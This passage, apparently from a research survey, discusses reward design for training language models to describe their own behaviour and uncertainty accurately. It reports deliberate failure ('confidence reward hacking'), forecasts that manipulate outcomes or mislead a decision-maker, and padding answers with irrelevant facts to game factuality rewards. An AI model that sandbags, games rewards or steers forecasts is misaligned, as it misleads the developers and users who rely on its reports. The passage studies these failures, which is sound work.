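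RLCR still gives a model little reward for improving on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.10 in both cases.

### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six sets of questions it had not trained on.

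| Reward | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| RLCR with log score | 59.5% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Brier only | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

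RLCR kept nearly all the accuracy of ordinary training and removed most of the calibration error. Results were similar on maths problems, where RLCR's accuracy was 72.7%, against 72.9% for ordinary training, and its calibration error was 0.10, against 0.26. Calibration improved less for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

Much of the improvement in the Brier score required no knowledge of individual questions. The model trained only for correctness scored 0.37, about what it would get by claiming 100% confidence every time. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% would score 0.621 × 0.379 = 0.235. Only the further drop to RLCR's 0.21 reflects an ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. RLCR produced some of that ability, since the model was more confident in the right answer 69% of the time when one right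 and one wrong answer were chosen at random, compared with 50% for guessing.

The model also wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. On maths problems, these analyses were "qualitatively generic" and often didn't mention any particular step of the solution. The reward depended on the answer, the number and the format, so a specific analysis raised the reward only if it led to a better answer or number.

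Damani and colleagues improved the analyses by first training the model to imitate 500 examples written by a stronger model. Its confidence then separated right from wrong maths answers better (78% on the same measure, up from 67%). But its accuracy outside maths fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, partly because it had started putting unrelated numbers in the answer field. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt raised that accuracy to 49.8%.

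### Confidence reward hacking

The log score did not make the model fail on purpose on HotpotQA, although the calculation shows that the model could gain by doing so. It did cause deliberate failure in a simpler experiment by Damani and colleagues, where the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The model could instead give an invalid answer with zero confidence, and under the log score it did so almost every time. Under the Brier score it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time.

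Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour on ordinary question sets and call it *confidence reward hacking*. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* covers any reward that gives *f*(*q*) for a right answer and *g*(*q*) for a wrong one, where *q* is the model's stated confidence. The reward must meet three conditions: raising *q* never lowers *f* or raises *g*, honest confidence is optimal, and a better answer never receives a lower reward.

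That last condition simplifies. An honest answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* *f*(*p*) + (1 − *p*) *g*(*p*) on average. When *p* rises slightly, the change in stated confidence has no first-order effect because honest confidence is already optimal, so the average reward changes at the rate *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*). Since *f* never falls and *g* never rises, this difference is smallest at the lowest confidence. The condition therefore requires only that a right answer given with almost no confidence earn at least as much as an equally unconfident wrong one.

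RLCR just passes, because a right answer and a wrong one both earn 0 when the model states zero confidence. If the Brier term is doubled, the right answer earns 1 − 2 = −1 and the wrong one still earns 0, so the reward fails. With the log score, the right answer's reward falls without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. A developer can still use the log score by giving it a small weight and banning extreme confidences. For example, a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, passes if the model may not state a confidence below about 0.5%.

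Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model under each scheme. The table gives its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed. It also gives a threshold for the model's chance of success. Below that threshold, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns more than an honest attempt.

| Reward | Failing pays below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
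| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the Brier term doubled, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, compared with training for correctness only. One would expect this if the model were choosing which questions to fail. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

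The condition identifies what a reward encourages, which may differ from what training produces. On one set of maths problems, the doubled Brier reward did almost no harm, even on hard problems that the model got right less than a third of the time. On a second set, the same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. Training with one reward that satisfies the condition still resulted in only 33% accuracy on the second set's easy problems, compared with 53% for training on correctness alone.

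The bonus for correct answers works because someone can mark the answers. Choosing a bonus for a behaviour such as giving way to a user is harder. If the model earned one point for holding firm, minus the Brier score, its expected reward would be *h*², where *h* is the probability that it holds firm. Training would then push it to hold firm every time, including when the user is right. A developer who wanted only an accurate description would also have chosen how the model behaves.

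### Forecasts that affect outcomes

A forecast can also change behaviour directly. If a model writes "I will probably give way" at the start of a conversation, those words become part of the input for each later reply. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyse such forecasts in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still accurate once the forecaster has made it.

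Suppose a model gives way 60% of the time when it forecasts 60%, and each extra 10 points in the forecast raises the actual rate by 5 points. Only a forecast of 60% matches the actual rate, and its expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). If the model forecasts 100% instead, it gives way 80% of the time and scores 0.20. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 20 points too high, and it also makes the model give way more often. The distortion is much smaller when the forecast has less influence. If 10 extra points raise the rate by only 2 points, the best forecast is about 63% and the actual rate is about 61%.

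Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule removes the problem in general. For every strictly proper rule, there is a case in which exactly one forecast is accurate but another scores better. Under mild conditions, if the effect of forecasts on outcomes varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate unless it lies at the edge of the possible range.

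They also simulated 948 random ways in which forecasts could affect five possible outcomes. Under the Brier score, the average distance between the best forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. A forecast that put one outcome about 7 percentage points too high and another 7 points too low would be off by that much.

With only two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired. But the penalties under such a rule vary enormously across the range of forecasts. It might penalize an error near 67% many times more than the same error near 50%, so a model trained on it could learn little where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, such as holding firm, softening and dropping an answer, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

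Even a rule that kept forecasts accurate would favour some behaviours over others. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. If the AI forecast a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, the actual chance would match the forecast. The expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, and lower is better, so an AI trained on the score has reason to avoid forecasting 60% but no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance.

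The strength of these incentives depends on the training method. One method treats the outcome as fixed and trains the model according to how a different forecast would have scored. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this leads to accurate forecasts and does not select outcomes for being predictable. Policy-gradient methods, the kind of reinforcement learning that RLCR uses, instead reinforce whichever sampled forecasts earned high rewards, including those that scored well because they made the outcome more predictable. The same incentive can return when a developer tries several training set-ups and keeps the one whose models score best.

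### Paying only for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues study a related case, in which someone reads the forecasts before choosing what to do. Suppose a company asks a model how often it would succeed at a task by each of two methods, and then uses the method with the higher figure. The true rates are 50% and 25%. If the model gives these rates, the company uses the first method and the model's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it instead forecasts 20% for the first method and 25% for the second, the company uses the second and the expected score improves to about 0.19. The company then has the worse method and never tests the false 20%.

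Ordinary scoring rules provably can't, in general, prevent a model from steering the behaviour it predicts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for yes-or-no forecasts, but constructs rules that discourage manipulation in a setting that includes audits.

The solution that Boeken and colleagues offer is to remove the part of the expected Brier score that depends on predictability, *p*(1 − *p*), and keep only (*p* − *q*)². An evaluator doesn't know the true rate *p*, but can estimate what remains from *n* repeated cases. If the observed rate is *r*, the estimate is

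(*r* − *q*)² − *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1).

For instance, if a model forecasts 10% on maths and gives way on one of ten questions, the estimate is 0 − 0.09/9 = −0.01. Individual estimates can be negative, but their average is exactly (*p* − *q*)². Under this score, a model that gives way on 90% of ethics questions does as well as one that always gives way, provided both forecast their rates correctly, and neither gains anything by changing its behaviour.

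The evaluator has to compute the score separately for each subject, because pooling maths and ethics would again make a constant 50% forecast look perfect. The score also depends only on cases that occur, so a false forecast about an option nobody chooses still doesn't lower it.

### Training explanations on recorded behaviour

Another way to remove the incentive is to record the model's behaviour before training and use the records as fixed labels. The model then gets no reward for becoming more predictable. But training may change its behaviour anyway, and the labels would then be out of date.

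Guo and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on three tasks. In one, the model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, such as "Hint: A". In another, it judged who was in the wrong in a Reddit story, with an instruction that framed the story in the first or third person. In the third, it decided whether to comply with a request from a user with a stated role. The researchers recorded what the model did with and without the hint, framing or role, then trained it to answer questions like "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?"

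They trained the model in two ways, one using the explanation labels alone and the other adding regularisation towards the original model's answers. They then measured the trained model's behaviour again and compared its explanations with both the old and the new records.

With regularisation, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. In cases where the two behaviours called for different explanations, the model's explanation agreed with its current behaviour 79% of the time on the hint task, 82% on the Reddit task and 63% on the refusal task. Without regularisation, the explanations fitted the original model better.

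Regularisation reduced the change in behaviour but did not stop it. During training on the hint task, the model's answers with and without the hint both matched the original model's about 86% of the time with regularisation, and about 54% without it. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues kept updating the labels so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour. Explanations tracked that behaviour when at least 70% of labels matched it, but not at 60% or below. Behaviour matched the original model's only about half the time throughout, so keeping the labels in line with the current model mattered more than keeping the model unchanged. Some of their other results don't fit this account, and they regard it as incomplete.

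The explanations may track behaviour because both rely on the same computation. Guo and colleagues copied internal activations from one prompt into another and measured how much this shifted the answer and the explanation. The two shifts correlated at 0.89 across positions in the network, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without regularisation.

### Did the behaviour become easier to explain?

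A simpler explanation is that the model's behaviour drifted towards something easy to describe. If it had stopped responding to hints, for example, the prediction "my answer would not change" would always be right. Guo and colleagues checked for this in two ways.

They first checked the behaviour itself and found that the various combinations of answers occurred about as often as before. The explanations were accurate both when the answer would change and when it would not, with scores above 88% on a measure on which a model scores zero if it never identifies one of the two cases.

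They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the new behaviour and its explanations. If the new behaviour had been easier to explain, this second model should have learned it better than the first had learned the original behaviour. Both matched their targets 78.5% of the time. The second model also explained the first model's behaviour less accurately than the first model explained its own.

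This is good evidence that the model's behaviour did not become trivial in that experiment. It is weaker evidence about training that directly rewards agreement between description and behaviour, because the fixed labels gave the model no reason to simplify its behaviour.

### What regularisation does and does not prevent

With fixed labels, regularisation only has to limit a side effect of training. But if more predictable behaviour increases the reward, regularisation works against that reward, and the outcome depends on their relative strength.

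Suppose the model in the running example always forecasts honestly how often it will give way, and its reward is minus the Brier score. Suppose training also penalises it for moving that rate away from its original value, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. On maths, where the original rate is 10%, the best rate is about 4% with a penalty coefficient of 1 and practically zero with a coefficient of 0.1. On ethics, the rate rises from 90% to about 96% with the larger coefficient and almost 100% with the smaller. The penalty therefore slows or limits the shift towards predictable behaviour, but no finite coefficient removes it entirely. Damani and colleagues make a similar point about training on calibration alone. They expect that such a penalty might reduce the collapse into wrong answers but would leave a constant pressure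 towards them.

The penalty also applies only to the prompts that developers include in it, so a model could keep its original behaviour on the hint questions and still change elsewhere.

Regularisation also cannot add variety that the original behaviour lacked. Guo and colleagues note that a model which refuses nearly every harmful request, whatever role the user claims, gives almost the same label each time. Training on those labels teaches it to repeat "my response would not change". That explanation will usually be correct, but keeping the model's behaviour fixed also keeps the labels nearly uniform.

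## Can vagueness be penalised directly?

Regularisation can only slow a drift towards vagueness. A *specificity penalty*, a scoring term that penalises broad or uncommitted claims, counters vagueness directly, but it needs a way to measure breadth. Breadth is easiest to measure for numerical ranges, where it is the width of the range.

Someone still has to decide how heavily to penalise vagueness. A contributor to the online discussion *The case for overconfidence is overstated* asks how large the reward for narrow ranges should be, since rewarding accuracy alone encourages people to widen them.

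### The interval score

The *interval score* settles the price by fixing how often a range may miss. The evaluator chooses a miss rate α, and the score for each range is

width + (2/α) × the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range.

Lower is better, and an outcome inside the range adds nothing. With α = 0.2, each unit of distance costs 10.

Suppose a model predicts a range for how many times it will give way in the next 100 conversations. The penalty is the width of the range plus 10 times the distance by which it misses the actual count. A range of 0 to 100 can't miss, so its penalty is always 100. A range of 40 to 60 has a penalty of 20 if the model gives way 55 times. If the model gives way 70 times, the range misses by 10 and the penalty is 20 + 10 × 10 = 120.

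Under these penalties, reporting an honest range gives the best expected score. Raising the top of the range by one unit adds 1 to the penalty for width, but takes 10 off the penalty for missing if the outcome lies further up. The extra unit is therefore worth adding as long as the chance of such an outcome is more than 10%. The best range leaves a 10% chance above it and, by the same argument, a 10% chance below it.

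The score also penalises a self-description for leaving out a pattern, such as a difference between subjects. For a batch of 100 questions, the best range for the model in the running example is 86 to 94 in ethics and 6 to 14 in maths, each with an expected score of about 10.4 (lower is better). If the model gave a single range for both subjects, its best choice would be 7 to 93, with an expected score of about 88.

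The evaluator's choice of α can still determine which of two forecasts scores better after both have been made. If the model gives way 70 times, the range 40 to 60 gets a penalty of 60 at α = 0.5 and 1,020 at α = 0.02, while 0 to 100 gets a penalty of 100 at both. So the evaluator has to announce α before the model answers. Units cause a similar problem. In an average over several behaviours, a range for reply length that is 200 words wide would outweigh a range for reversals that is eight wide, so the evaluator also has to decide how many words should count as much as one reversal.

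### The coverage-width criterion

A width penalty without this kind of derivation can fail badly. Engineers who forecast wind power and electricity demand have used one called the *coverage-width criterion*, and *Large width penalization for neural network-based prediction interval estimation* (2024) describes its use as a training loss for neural networks. If the ranges contain the outcome at least as often as they should, the score is their average width. If they fall short of that rate by *s*, the score is the average width multiplied by 1 + e^(η*s*), where η is any positive number the evaluator chooses. Lower scores are better.

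Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"*, showed how to exploit a score based on coverage and average width. In their example, a quantity between 0 and 1 usually lands near 0 or near 1. The ideal range with 90% coverage runs from 0.017 to 0.983 and scores 0.966, its width. A forecaster who knows nothing can instead answer "0 to 1" nine times in ten and "exactly 0.5" the rest of the time, at random. These ranges also contain the outcome 90% of the time, but their average width is only 0.9, so they score better.

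The trick works because the criterion averages width and coverage separately. The interval score compares each range with its own outcome, so every "exactly 0.5" adds a large penalty. At α = 0.1, the expected interval score is 0.98 for the ideal range and 1.65 for the trick. Pinson and Tastu note that simple proper rules already existed and trace them to Winkler's 1972 work.

Because the formula multiplies by width, a forecaster who always names a single number gets a perfect score of 0, however often the number is wrong. A model trained on this score could learn to say "I will give way exactly 50 times" before every batch.

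### What people want from an estimate

Readers also penalise vagueness. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked people to rank estimates of various quantities, including the number of United Nations member countries in 1987. Participants knew that the answer was 159, yet 90% preferred the estimate "140 to 150" to "50 to 300", even though only the wider range contained the answer.

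To account for such choices, Yaniv and Foster proposed a score that trades accuracy against informativeness:

*L* = |*t* − *m*| / *g* + *k* ln *g*.

Here *t* is the true value, *m* the middle of the range, *g* its width and *k* the weight on informativeness. Lower scores are better. The first term divides the error by the width, because people hold speakers to the precision they claim. *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives the example of two people who both arrive at 5:15. The one who promised to come at "5:00 pm" seems later than the one who promised "fivish".

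*Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison* (Isengildina and Mattos, 2015) gives the original estimate of *k* as 0.74. With this value, "140 to 150" scores 14/10 + 0.74 × ln 10 = 3.10 and "50 to 300" scores 16/250 + 0.74 × ln 250 = 4.15, so the formula ranks the two answers as the participants did.

Their preference may have been reasonable. The narrow estimate also has the better interval score at α = 0.2 (100 against 250, where lower is better), though the broad one does better at α = 0.05 (250 against 370). People who want a rough figure and people who need a safe bound can reasonably disagree about which estimate is better.

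But *L* would be a poor training target, because a model that learned to please these readers would give ranges that miss the truth more often than not. If a speaker expects an average error of *e*, the width that minimises *L* is *e*/*k*, or about 1.35*e*. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range of that width contains the truth only 41% of the time.

People's own ranges miss about as often. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer to general-knowledge questions. 43% of the ranges did, and the typical participant would have needed ranges 17 times wider to reach 95%. Ordinary overconfidence could produce the same result, so this doesn't prove that people narrow their ranges to be informative. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) offer more direct evidence. Their participants could make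 an answer as coarse as they liked, yet they often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, especially when they knew little.

Yaniv and Foster suggest that timing adds to the pressure to be informative, because a listener can tell at once whether an estimate is informative but usually finds out later whether it was accurate. Likewise, to someone rating a model's self-description, "I give way on ethics and not on maths" looks more helpful than "I sometimes give way", but the rater cannot check either claim. Training on such ratings would penalise vagueness, but it would also reward specific claims that are false.

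The weight also varies between settings. Isengildina and Mattos asked 39 students how much they would pay for forecasts of a share price, and estimated *k* at 1.46, about twice the earlier figure. With that weight, the best range would contain the truth only about 22% of the time. But the students would also pay roughly $4 extra for a forecast that contained the final price, which *L* has no term for. The experiment used a reference forecast priced at $30, and the researchers warn against reading much into the exact values.

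### A flat bonus for committing

Text has no width, so an evaluator has to decide what counts as breadth. A simple approach adds a bonus *w* for each case in which a description rules something out. The table applies this to the running example, with a judge checking one case at a time.

| Self-description | Agreement | Cases with a commitment | Score, *w* = 0.05 | Score, *w* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
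| "I never give way" | 0.50 | all | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| "I give way on ethics and not on maths" | 0.90 | all | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| "I don't give way on maths; on ethics I may" | 0.95 | half | 0.975 | 1.05 |
| "I sometimes give way" | 1.00 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A bonus of 0.05 is too small to change the order. A bonus of 0.20 puts the useful description first.

A commitment that is right with probability *p* scores *p* + *w* on average, where *w* is the bonus for committing, and a vague statement scores 1. Committing therefore scores higher whenever *p* is more than 1 − *w*. With a bonus of 0.20, a model does better to commit only when it is more than 80% sure, so the developer sets a confidence threshold by choosing the bonus.

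No single threshold suits every behaviour. If a model holds firm on history questions 70% of the time, a bonus of 0.20 leads it to say "I may give way", which leaves out its tendency to hold firm. Raising the bonus to 0.40 leads it to say "I hold firm", which is false 30% of the time and still doesn't state the 70% rate.

A bonus above 0.50 rewards guessing. Suppose a model gives way half the time on every topic, with no pattern to report. With a bonus of 0.60, an invented rule such as "I give way on ethics and not on maths" scores 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10, while the honest "I give way about half the time and can't say when" scores 1.

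The bonus also depends on how the evaluator divides up behaviour. If the outcomes are "gives way" and "holds firm", then "I never apologise when I give way" rules out neither and gets no bonus. If the evaluator splits "gives way" into giving way with and without an apology, the same sentence gets the full bonus, though it is no more useful for deciding whether to trust the model's maths.

### Broadening a claim until it is safe

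Conformal linguistic calibration, the method described earlier that widens a claim to cover more of a model's sampled answers, lets the user set a tolerable error rate instead of penalising breadth. Jiang and colleagues treat a claim as the set of situations in which it would be true. Broadening the claim adds situations to the set, and "I don't know" includes all of them.

In their experiments, Llama-3-8B answered each question 100 times. GPT-4o then wrote a series of claims for each question, with coverage ranging from about 20 of the 100 answers to all of them. To decide how much coverage to require, the researchers used a separate set of questions with known answers. For each level of coverage, they tested the hypothesis that the error rate was above the limit, and they accepted only levels at which they could reject it.

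One question was where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The model's most common answer, Kiev, was wrong, and so was the claim that the birthplace was a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine. The next, vaguer claim, that it was a major cultural centre of Ukraine, was right.

Jiang and colleagues measured a claim's specificity by how surprising it is to someone who has read only the question. The measure is minus the logarithm of the claim's probability, as estimated by a separate model. A claim with a probability of one in ten gets 2.3 nats, and a claim with a probability of one in a thousand gets 6.9. The researchers replaced people's names with "PersonX" so that the estimates would not draw on memorised facts.

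As the required coverage rose, the share of correct claims steadily increased and specificity steadily fell. The share of correct claims stayed close to the guaranteed minimum, which suggests that the claims were no broader than they had to be. Telling a model to rewrite its answer until it was confident enough worked much less well, because the rewrites soon lost most of their content. The written claims did not always match the sets of answers they were meant to describe. One of the researchers worked out by hand which answers 53 of the claims allowed. The claims included 91% of the intended answers, and 81% of the answers they allowed were intended.

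For self-descriptions, the answer key would be a record of the model's behaviour. The guarantee would apply to the average error rate across all questions, so a model could stay below 10% even if most of its claims about one rare behaviour were false. The guarantee would also stop holding if later training changed the model's behaviour.

A more basic problem is that the method can only broaden a claim if the sampled answers differ. In Blandfort and Pawar's evaluation of misuse under pressure, for instance, every model wrongly put its own rate at 0%. If all 100 samples give that answer, the set already covers every sample and the method has no other answer to add, even though the calibration test would detect the errors.

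Surprise would also be dangerous to use as a reward. Jiang and colleagues only report it, but suppose a developer rewarded a model for it. Readers who expect the model to be firmer on maths than on ethics might give a probability of 20% to "I give way on ethics and not on maths" and 2% to the reverse. If the first description were true, the false one would still count as far more specific, at 3.9 nats against 1.6.

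### Rewarding detail

Counting correct facts would seem to solve this, since false ones earn nothing. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested such a reward on long answers to factual questions. An automatic checker broke each answer into separate claims and looked for evidence on the web. If it found *T* claims and evidence for *F* of them, the reward was

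*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ (if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's).

The terms reward precision, detail and relevance. If only precision were rewarded, a model could score well by saying little, because an answer with one fact, if correct, is as precise as an answer with fifty correct facts. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in a preliminary stage, when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers. Precision rose by 10.9 points, but the number of supported facts fell by a quarter.

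They then used reinforcement learning with different combinations of the three terms. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
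| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points. The answers also contained more supported facts than before, but the judge rated them less favourably. The precision term may have encouraged some of the extra facts. Its denominator includes a 1 to prevent division by zero, so one correct claim out of one earns 0.50 and nine out of nine earn 0.90.

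The apparent exploit was to state irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A model asked how it responds to objections could likewise recite true statements about its context window and the languages it speaks.

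Adding a reward for detail made this worse. Precision and detail both improved, because general facts are easy to get right, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The detail term was tiny, adding only about 0.002 to the reward when the number of supported facts rose from 30 to 38. Developers would have had trouble using the size of the weight to predict how much the answers would change.

The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% but slightly reduced precision. When detail had a larger weight, the win rate fell below 50% again. These win rates should be treated with some caution, because the relevance term rewarded the model in training for answers that a judge preferred to the original model's. Chen and colleagues used a weaker judge for training than for testing, which reduces the overlap between the reward and the test, but no people rated the answers.

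*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards for completeness, which do not penalise padding. Each medical question came with a checklist of points a good answer should cover, and the standard reward was the weighted share of points covered. Training Qwen2.5-7B on this reward raised coverage from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the answers became almost four times as long. The share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%, and a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 3.1% of the time.

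Adding two checklist items, one against unnecessary content and one against errors, raised the win rate to only 4.3%. Ryu and colleagues had more success measuring padding sentence by sentence. Each point on the checklist carries one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, so five sentences making the same point get a fifth each. A sentence counts towards precision if it is correct and its total credit reaches a threshold set by a language model.

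The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, which stays low if either is low. An answer with 90% coverage and 10% precision gets 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.50. With this reward, coverage reached 32.5%, precision 53.2% and the win rate 68.0%. The answers were less than half as long as under the standard reward.

A checklist could also keep self-descriptions on topic. An item such as "states whether the model gives way when a user objects" would deny credit for facts about context windows. But "I sometimes give way" satisfies that item, so the checklist would have to require rates or conditions, and someone would have to know which ones matter. Judging necessity is also difficult. On that task, the judgements of Ryu and colleagues' grading model correlated at only 0.53 with the majority view of three stronger models.

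### Rewarding confidence

A developer might avoid these measurement problems by penalising uncertainty itself. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search*, a method that looks for knowledge inside a model and needs such a penalty. The method takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and feeds the model two versions, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". A small classifier, or probe, reads the model's internal activations for each version and gives a probability that it is true, written *p*⁺ for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "No" version.

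Training uses no right answers. It relies on the fact that exactly one of the two versions can be true, so the probabilities should add up to 1. The consistency loss is

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))².

A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything satisfies the consistency condition but reveals nothing about the model's knowledge. To exclude this solution, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)², which is zero only if the probe assigns probability zero to at least one of the versions.

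| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows why the confidence loss isn't enough by itself, since a probe that labels both versions false would satisfy it. With both losses, the probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% when Burns and colleagues took the answers from the models' outputs. Probes trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%.

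The last two rows have the same total, although the answer is yes in one and no in the other. The losses therefore can't show which answer is right, and Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem goes much further. Suppose questions are sorted into two groups by any rule, such as whether they contain an even number of letters. A probe that gives *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 in one group, and the reverse in the other, has a total loss of zero. The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so the researchers also ran experiments.

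Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of them had learned to detect the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, a character called Alice gave her opinion in the prompt, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's. Simpler methods that only find the most prominent difference between activations gave similar results. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the consistency structure had little effect on what the probes learned.

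The same two losses would fail on self-descriptions, because the confidence loss penalises hedging without favouring the true answer. A model asked separately for the probability that it gives way on ethics and the probability that it holds firm would get a perfect score for answering 100% and 0%, or 0% and 100%, whatever it does in practice.

Comparing the answers with behaviour would restore a reason to be accurate, but the confidence loss would still distort them. Suppose a developer adds it at full weight to the Brier score, and the model reports a probability *p* for a behaviour whose true rate *q* is above 50%. The expected total is

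(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)²,

which is lowest at *p* = (*q* + 1)/2. A model that gives way on 90% of ethics questions would do best to report 95%, and one that gives way on 60% would do best to report 80%. The model that gives way half the time on everything would be better off reporting either 25% or 75% than the accurate 50%, and the score would be the same whichever it chose.

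## How should refusing to answer be scored?

Penalising uncertainty leaves a model with no honest option when it doesn't know the answer. Letting it reply "I don't know" provides one, but the evaluator then has to decide how to score that reply. If only errors lose points, the safest policy is to reply "I don't know" every time, but if that reply scores the same as an error, the best policy is to guess.

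Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions about its own behaviour. On 40 of them its answer has a 90% chance of being right, and on the other 60 it can only guess, with a 25% chance.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score if only errors count | Score if only right answers count | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 51 | 49 | −49 | 51 | 2 |
| Answers the 40 | 36 | 4 | −4 | 36 | 32 |
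| Answers nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last column puts the sensible policy first.

### TruthfulQA and the uninformative truth

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model that answered "No comment" to every question would have been perfectly truthful. They therefore also marked whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question.

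| Who answered | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), default prompt | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| UnifiedQA (60 million parameters) | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% |
| A person with internet access | 94% | – | 87% |

The tiny UnifiedQA model ties with the best version of GPT-3 when scored on truth alone. The prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised GPT-3's share of true answers by almost 38 percentage points but its share of true and informative answers by only 3, so most of the improvement came from uninformative answers.

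The test for informativeness was lenient, since an answer could pass by being potentially relevant to the question. "I sometimes give way" would probably pass.

By 2025 most benchmarks had the opposite fault. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) checked ten popular ones in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking guide could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing made-up facts. When a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, any answer that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that knows only that a birthday falls in autumn therefore does better to answer "September 30" than "Sometime in autumn".

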